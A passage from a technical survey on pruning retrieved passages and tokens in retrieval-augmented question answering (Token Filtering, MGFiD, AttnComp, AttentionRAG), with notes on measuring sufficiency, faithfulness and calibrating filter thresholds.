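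Milder filters favored the gold passage less. When the filter kept 30% of the tokens, the gold passage lost its lead on MS MARCO and Natural Questions, and at 50% it hardly stood out on MS MARCO. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a passage with 1% of the input can supply at most 10% of the selected tokens when the filter keeps a tenth, but only 2% when it keeps half. That limit doesn't explain why other passages overtook the gold one. It looks as if a few tokens in the gold passage attract strong attention and the rest attract no more than average, so that below the top tenth a token's rank is a poor guide to relevance.

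### How much of the saving comes from filtering

Combining Token Filtering with a layer-skipping method called CALM cut the time the base-size reader took to write its answers by 62.2% on MS MARCO, 54.9% on Natural Questions and 40.9% on ELI5, with a loss of at most 2% in ROUGE-L. CALM, introduced in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022), stops computing an output token at an intermediate decoder layer once a confidence score passes a threshold. Layer skipping alone could save a lot of computation. On news summaries, Schuster and colleagues tested an ideal rule that always stopped at the earliest layer whose prediction matched the last layer's. It used an average of 1.53 of 8 layers, and ROUGE-L fell only from 38.32 to 38.24.

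Token Filtering alone saved only limited time because the remaining tokens still had to go through every layer. It made no significant difference on Natural Questions, so most of the 54.9% saving there presumably comes from layer skipping. The search for the best settings also varied the number of passages from 5 to 100, and using fewer passages saves time even without attention-based filtering.

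Filtering improved quality more than speed. It raised ROUGE-L from 24.3 to 24.8 on MS MARCO and from 26.2 to 26.7 on ELI5, but on ELI5 it lowered F1, another measure of word overlap, from 31.5 to 30.3. Berchansky and colleagues suggest that removing redundant tokens early lets the model attend better to the rest. This is possible, but the gains are small and the two measures moved in opposite directions on ELI5.

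Word overlap can also miss a change in content that would matter far more to a user than half a point of ROUGE-L. In one of their examples, the question is why cranberry juice is good for the kidneys. Both versions of the reader produce answers that begin by denying that it is. The ordinary reader's answer then advises against drinking it with an infection, whereas the answer from the reader with filtering and layer skipping mentions studies suggesting that it may help with a urinary tract infection.

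### Early layers or late layers

The choice of layers 2 and 3 is surprising because Akimoto and colleagues found that their short-answer readers, which also had 12 decoder layers, became selective only from layer 7 on. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

Akimoto and colleagues measured attention at the first output token, where the queries of the earliest layers hold little information. By the 20th token, the query also contains the text written so far, so a decoder could find the passage it is drawing on by matching words, which early layers may well be able to do. Kobayashi and colleagues saw something similar in translation, where early layers attended to the source of the word just written. The curves for MS MARCO and Natural Questions also fit this explanation, since the gold passage's share in the lower layers is high from about token 10 on.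 On these two datasets the reference answer is the gold passage itself, which makes matching easy. Word matching explains less on ELI5, where Reddit users wrote the answers.

The measures also differ, because Akimoto and colleagues summed attention weights while Berchansky and colleagues counted tokens. Suppose one token among 20,000 takes half of a layer's attention. Its passage then has at least 50% of the weight, but that token is only one of the 2,000 that a 10% filter selects. If late layers concentrate on a few answer words while early layers spread moderate attention over a whole relevant passage, late layers will score higher when weights are summed, and early layers when tokens are counted. The count is arguably the better guide for a token filter, which has to keep enough of the passage for the reader to write a paragraph from it.

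Running both measures on one reader, at output tokens 1 and 20, would show how much each difference matters. The choice of layer matters less than the conflict suggests. Berchansky and colleagues searched all layers and output tokens 1 to 20, and judged each setting by the speed and quality of the answers. In preliminary tests, averaging the scores over all layers up to the chosen one did not change the filter's quality.

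### A trained relevance head

*Multi-Granularity Guided Fusion-in-Decoder* (Choi, Lee and Lee, 2024) filters passages by a trained score instead of by attention. Its reader, MGFiD, turns the first vector of each encoded input into a logit and applies a softmax over the 20 passages to get their scores. Training raises the scores of passages that contain an accepted answer and that a large language model judged sufficient to answer the question. The decoder reads only the passages that score above 0.05.

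On average, 4.8 of the 20 passages remain on Natural Questions and 7.7 on TriviaQA. Test EM fell from 50.1 to 49.7 on Natural Questions and stayed at 68.3 on TriviaQA. The standard deviation between training runs was 0.3 to 0.5 points on Natural Questions, so the drop there may be due to chance.

Choi and colleagues found the 0.05 cut-off by trying values between 0 and 0.1. With 20 passages, it equals the uniform share, $1/N$, but with 100 it would be five times that share.

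A threshold should beat a fixed count because questions differ in how many useful passages they have. On average, 4.5 of the top 20 passages contain an answer string on Natural Questions, compared with 8.9 on TriviaQA. The filter did keep more passages on TriviaQA. The direct comparison is less convincing, because on the Natural Questions development set the threshold scored 49.1 EM and keeping the five best passages scored 48.8, a difference of about 26 questions out of 8,757 for a single trained model.

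The head also ranks passages better than cross-attention does. It ranked a passage containing an answer string first for 62.2% of development questions, compared with 58.6% for the summed cross-attention of an ordinary reader and 49.9% for the retriever. Some of this lead is expected, since the head's training labels also started from answer strings. Its practical advantage is that its scores, unlike cross-attention scores, are available before decoding begins.

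Filtering earlier can also save encoder time. *KG-FiD* (2021) uses a knowledge graph to rerank the passages partway through the encoder, and only a fixed number of them continue. With reranking after 6 of 24 encoder layers, the large reader took 0.70 seconds per question and scored 52.0 EM on Natural Questions. An ordinary reader scored 51.9 in 1.65 seconds with a hundred passages, and 50.3 in 0.74 seconds with forty. Starting with a hundred passages and dropping some partway was therefore more accurate than fully encoding forty in about the same time, although the graph may account for some of the gain.

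### Pruning prompts for decoder-only models

Recent work has moved the same idea to decoder-only models, where a first model shortens the retrieved text and a second answers from what remains. *AttentionRAG* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) turns the question into an unfinished answer. For example, "Where is Daniel?" becomes "Daniel is in the", and the attention of the next token shows which parts of the text the model weights most when it predicts the missing word. The method splits the text into chunks. In each chunk, it sums that token's attention over all layers and keeps the sentences that contain the top $k$ tokens. If the model completes the sentence with "none", the method drops the whole chunk.

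The separate check is necessary because attention weights sum to one within each chunk. Even a useless chunk therefore has a top $k$, and weights from different chunks aren't comparable.

Accuracy fell in most of Fang and colleagues' comparisons, although they write that their compression maintains or exceeds the accuracy of the full text. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for both steps, EM dropped from 0.50 to 0.45 on HotpotQA, with text 3.7 times shorter, and from 0.49 to 0.39 on 2WikiMQA, with text 6.3 times shorter. These results were still better than those of the token-pruning methods in the comparison.

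*AttnComp* (Luo, Cao and Luo, 2025) applies the total-weight rule to a hundred documents. It runs the first 13 layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adds one cross-attention layer and measures the attention from the question to each document. The rule keeps documents in descending order of score until their total reaches 0.95, but stops early if it reaches a document with a score below 0.01 ($1/N$ for a hundred documents).

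The total also includes attention to a fixed instruction placed before the documents. Luo and colleagues train the added layer to attend to the instruction when no document is relevant. The instruction alone can then reach 0.95, and the filter returns an empty list. Without the instruction, the softmax would have to distribute all its weight among the documents, even if none were relevant. FiD's decoder has no equivalent input unless a developer adds one with the question and no passage text.

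The filter kept between 0 and 23 documents, with an average of 7.5 on HotpotQA and 3.7 on the simpler questions of PopQA. Over five benchmarks, accuracy averaged 44.2%, against 42.3% with all hundred documents, and the two steps together took 49% of the original time. Training mattered, because the untrained version often gave high attention to irrelevant documents. It mattered most when the attention came from an unsuitable layer:

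| Llama layers before the added one | Accuracy, untrained | Compression, untrained | Accuracy, trained | Compression, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12.4 | 38x | 41.8 | 7.8x |
| 13 | 44.2 | 6.2x | 44.2 | 17.0x |
| 15 | 40.9 | 18.7x | 43.7 | 14.9x |
| 23 | 26.2 | 215x | 43.5 | 7.5x |
| 31 | 26.1 | 216x | 41.8 | 5.8x |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the middle layers are naturally good at filtering. Judging by the compression figures, the other layers seem to fail for two different reasons. At 215x compression, the filter keeps about half a document per question, and the accuracy of 26% is close to the 24.3% the model reaches with no documents. Late layers probably give most of their weight to the instruction, so the total-weight rule stops almost at once, though their ranking of the documents may be fine. After 7 layers, the filter keeps two or three documents, but accuracy is half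 what it would be without any. The ranking itself must be bad there, and the wrong documents mislead the model.

This may also explain why late layers did well for Fang and colleagues. On HotpotQA, EM was 0.35 with the first third of the layers, 0.38 with the middle third, 0.40 with the last third and 0.42 with all of them. Their top-$k$ rule selects only within the retrieved text, so attention to an instruction doesn't harm the selection. Like Akimoto and colleagues, they also read attention just before the model writes the answer.

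*EnComp* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2026) does not use attention scores. It trains an encoder to predict each sentence's marginal contribution, using counterfactual training signals. Its accuracy was comparable to that of the strongest alternative, with 3.7 times less peak memory. This prediction target suits a filter because developers want to know how much deleting a sentence would worsen the answer.

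### Why unchanged accuracy doesn't show faithfulness

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models, measures sufficiency and comprehensiveness by changes in probability. If $D$ is the full list of passages, $K$ the kept ones and $y$ the reader's original answer, its measures become

$$\text{sufficiency} = P(y \mid q, D) - P(y \mid q, K)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = P(y \mid q, D) - P(y \mid q, D \setminus K)$$

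On this scale, a good filter has a sufficiency value near zero, and a faithful account of what the answer depended on should also have a high comprehensiveness value. Unchanged accuracy is weak evidence of sufficiency, because accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change, and it is no evidence of comprehensiveness.

Sufficiency is easy to achieve when several passages contain the answer. If nine of 20 passages contain it, which is about the average for TriviaQA, a filter that kept eight passages at random would retain at least one of the nine 99.9% of the time. With four such passages and five kept, which is closer to Natural Questions, the figure is 72%. The filter may well delete the passage that the reader originally used, in which case the reader takes the answer from another.

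Memory has the same effect. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the model answered 34.1% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions correctly with no documents and 34.7% with all hundred, so a filter that deleted everything would lose only 0.6 points. The problem also affects their training data. They label documents as relevant if the untrained filter keeps them consistently, and they accept the labels if a model then answers correctly from those documents. A model that has memorized the answer can give it even when the documents are irrelevant, so wrong labels can be accepted too.

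A gain in accuracy isn't evidence of faithfulness either. In the Disney example, filtering out the passages about the attraction might have corrected the answer by removing what the original answer depended on.

However, unlike a score alone, filtering can guarantee that deleted passages affect the new answer only through the choice of what to keep. This holds when the final model receives only the kept text, as in AttnComp-style prompt pruning. It doesn't hold for Token Filtering, because the first $t$ tokens of the answer come from the full input and stay in the decoder's context. It doesn't hold for MGFiD either, because the decoder starts from an "anchor vector" that combines promising sentences from all 20 passages, including those that the filter then drops.

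The new answer may still lack support in the kept text. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how often a model's citations support its statements after different kinds of compression, using an automatic judge that nobody has calibrated against human judgments. When filters kept whole sentences, citation precision ranged from 0.43 to 0.49 as the text shrank from a half to a tenth of its original length, while answer quality declined. When the passages were rewritten as summaries, citations scored 0.86 against the summaries but 0.12 against the original passages. Token pruning showed a similar gap, with 0.53 against the pruned text and 0.10 against the original passages, in an implementation that kept no record of where each token came from. A FiD filter can easily keep that record, because every row of the encoder's output belongs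 to a known passage.

### Choosing and checking a cut-off

A developer first has to decide what the filter must preserve. Schuster and colleagues distinguish two aims for layer skipping that fit filtering equally well. One is agreement with the full system. If $y_D$ is the answer from all passages, $y_K$ the answer after filtering and $\Delta$ a measure of how different two texts are, the requirement is

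$$\Pr\big(\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(y_K, y_D)] \le \delta\,\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

The probability refers to the random draw of questions used to set the threshold. With $\delta = 0.02$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, a developer can be 95% confident that the average difference is at most 0.02. This requires no reference answers, so the developer can use any collection of real user questions. The other aim is to limit the added error. For this, the developer replaces $\Delta$ with the increase in error against reference answers. The filter can then change an answer as long as errors don't increase on average, which suits a system where only accuracy matters. Schuster and colleagues provide a calibration method for both aims.

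For a FiD reader, the whole check could run as follows:

1. Collect questions with the retriever, the reader and the number of passages that the system will use, and set some aside for the end.
2. Turn the scores into shares, and express the cut-off as a multiple of $1/N$ or as a total weight.
3. For each candidate cut-off, record the number of passages kept, the accuracy, the share of original answers that survive and the drop in the original answer's log-probability.
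4. Run the same tests with equally many passages chosen at random, with the retriever's top passages and with no passages.
5. Reverse the filter, so that the reader gets only what the filter would have dropped, and see how many original answers survive.
6. Choose the strictest cut-off that meets the requirement, and test it once on the questions set aside.

It is useful to count separately how many answers stay the same after filtering, because accuracy shows only the net change. MGFiD's drop from 50.1 to 49.7 EM corresponds to about 14 of 3,610 questions. The filter may have made 14 correct answers wrong and corrected none, or made 100 wrong and corrected 86. An exact comparison is enough for short answers, but for paragraph-length answers someone has to check whether the claims are the same, as the cranberry example shows.

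A filter should be judged by how much it improves on the baselines in step 4, which can be strong. On TriviaQA, Fang and colleagues deleted random tokens until the text was 1.7 times shorter, and EM was still 0.76, compared with 0.87 for the full text. If many answers also survive in step 5, the passages repeat each other or the reader can answer without them, and step 3 can't show that the filter picked the passages the reader used. The most informative questions are those the reader gets wrong without passages and whose answer appears in only one or two.

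The final test needs a reasonable number of questions. If the filter changes none of 300 answers, the true rate of change could still be 1% (at 95% confidence). Reusing the questions that selected the cut-off makes the result look better than it is, and so does tuning a system to the test. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows the effect of such tuning on the measures from *ERASER*. On yes/no questions, a wrapper around an attention-based explanation raised its comprehensiveness score from 0.05 to 0.59 while the model's F1 stayed at 58.4.

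A threshold also needs rechecking whenever part of the system changes. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) varied the threshold of a filter that scores passages by information gain and allows one passage per question. On all five benchmarks, answer quality rose to a single peak and then fell, because a low threshold admits noise and a high one removes evidence. The peak was near small positive values each time, but the paper advises searching that range again after changing the model or task. Attention-based FiD filters also need rechecking when the reader changes, because two readers trained on passage lists of different quality can give the same passage quite different shares of attention.
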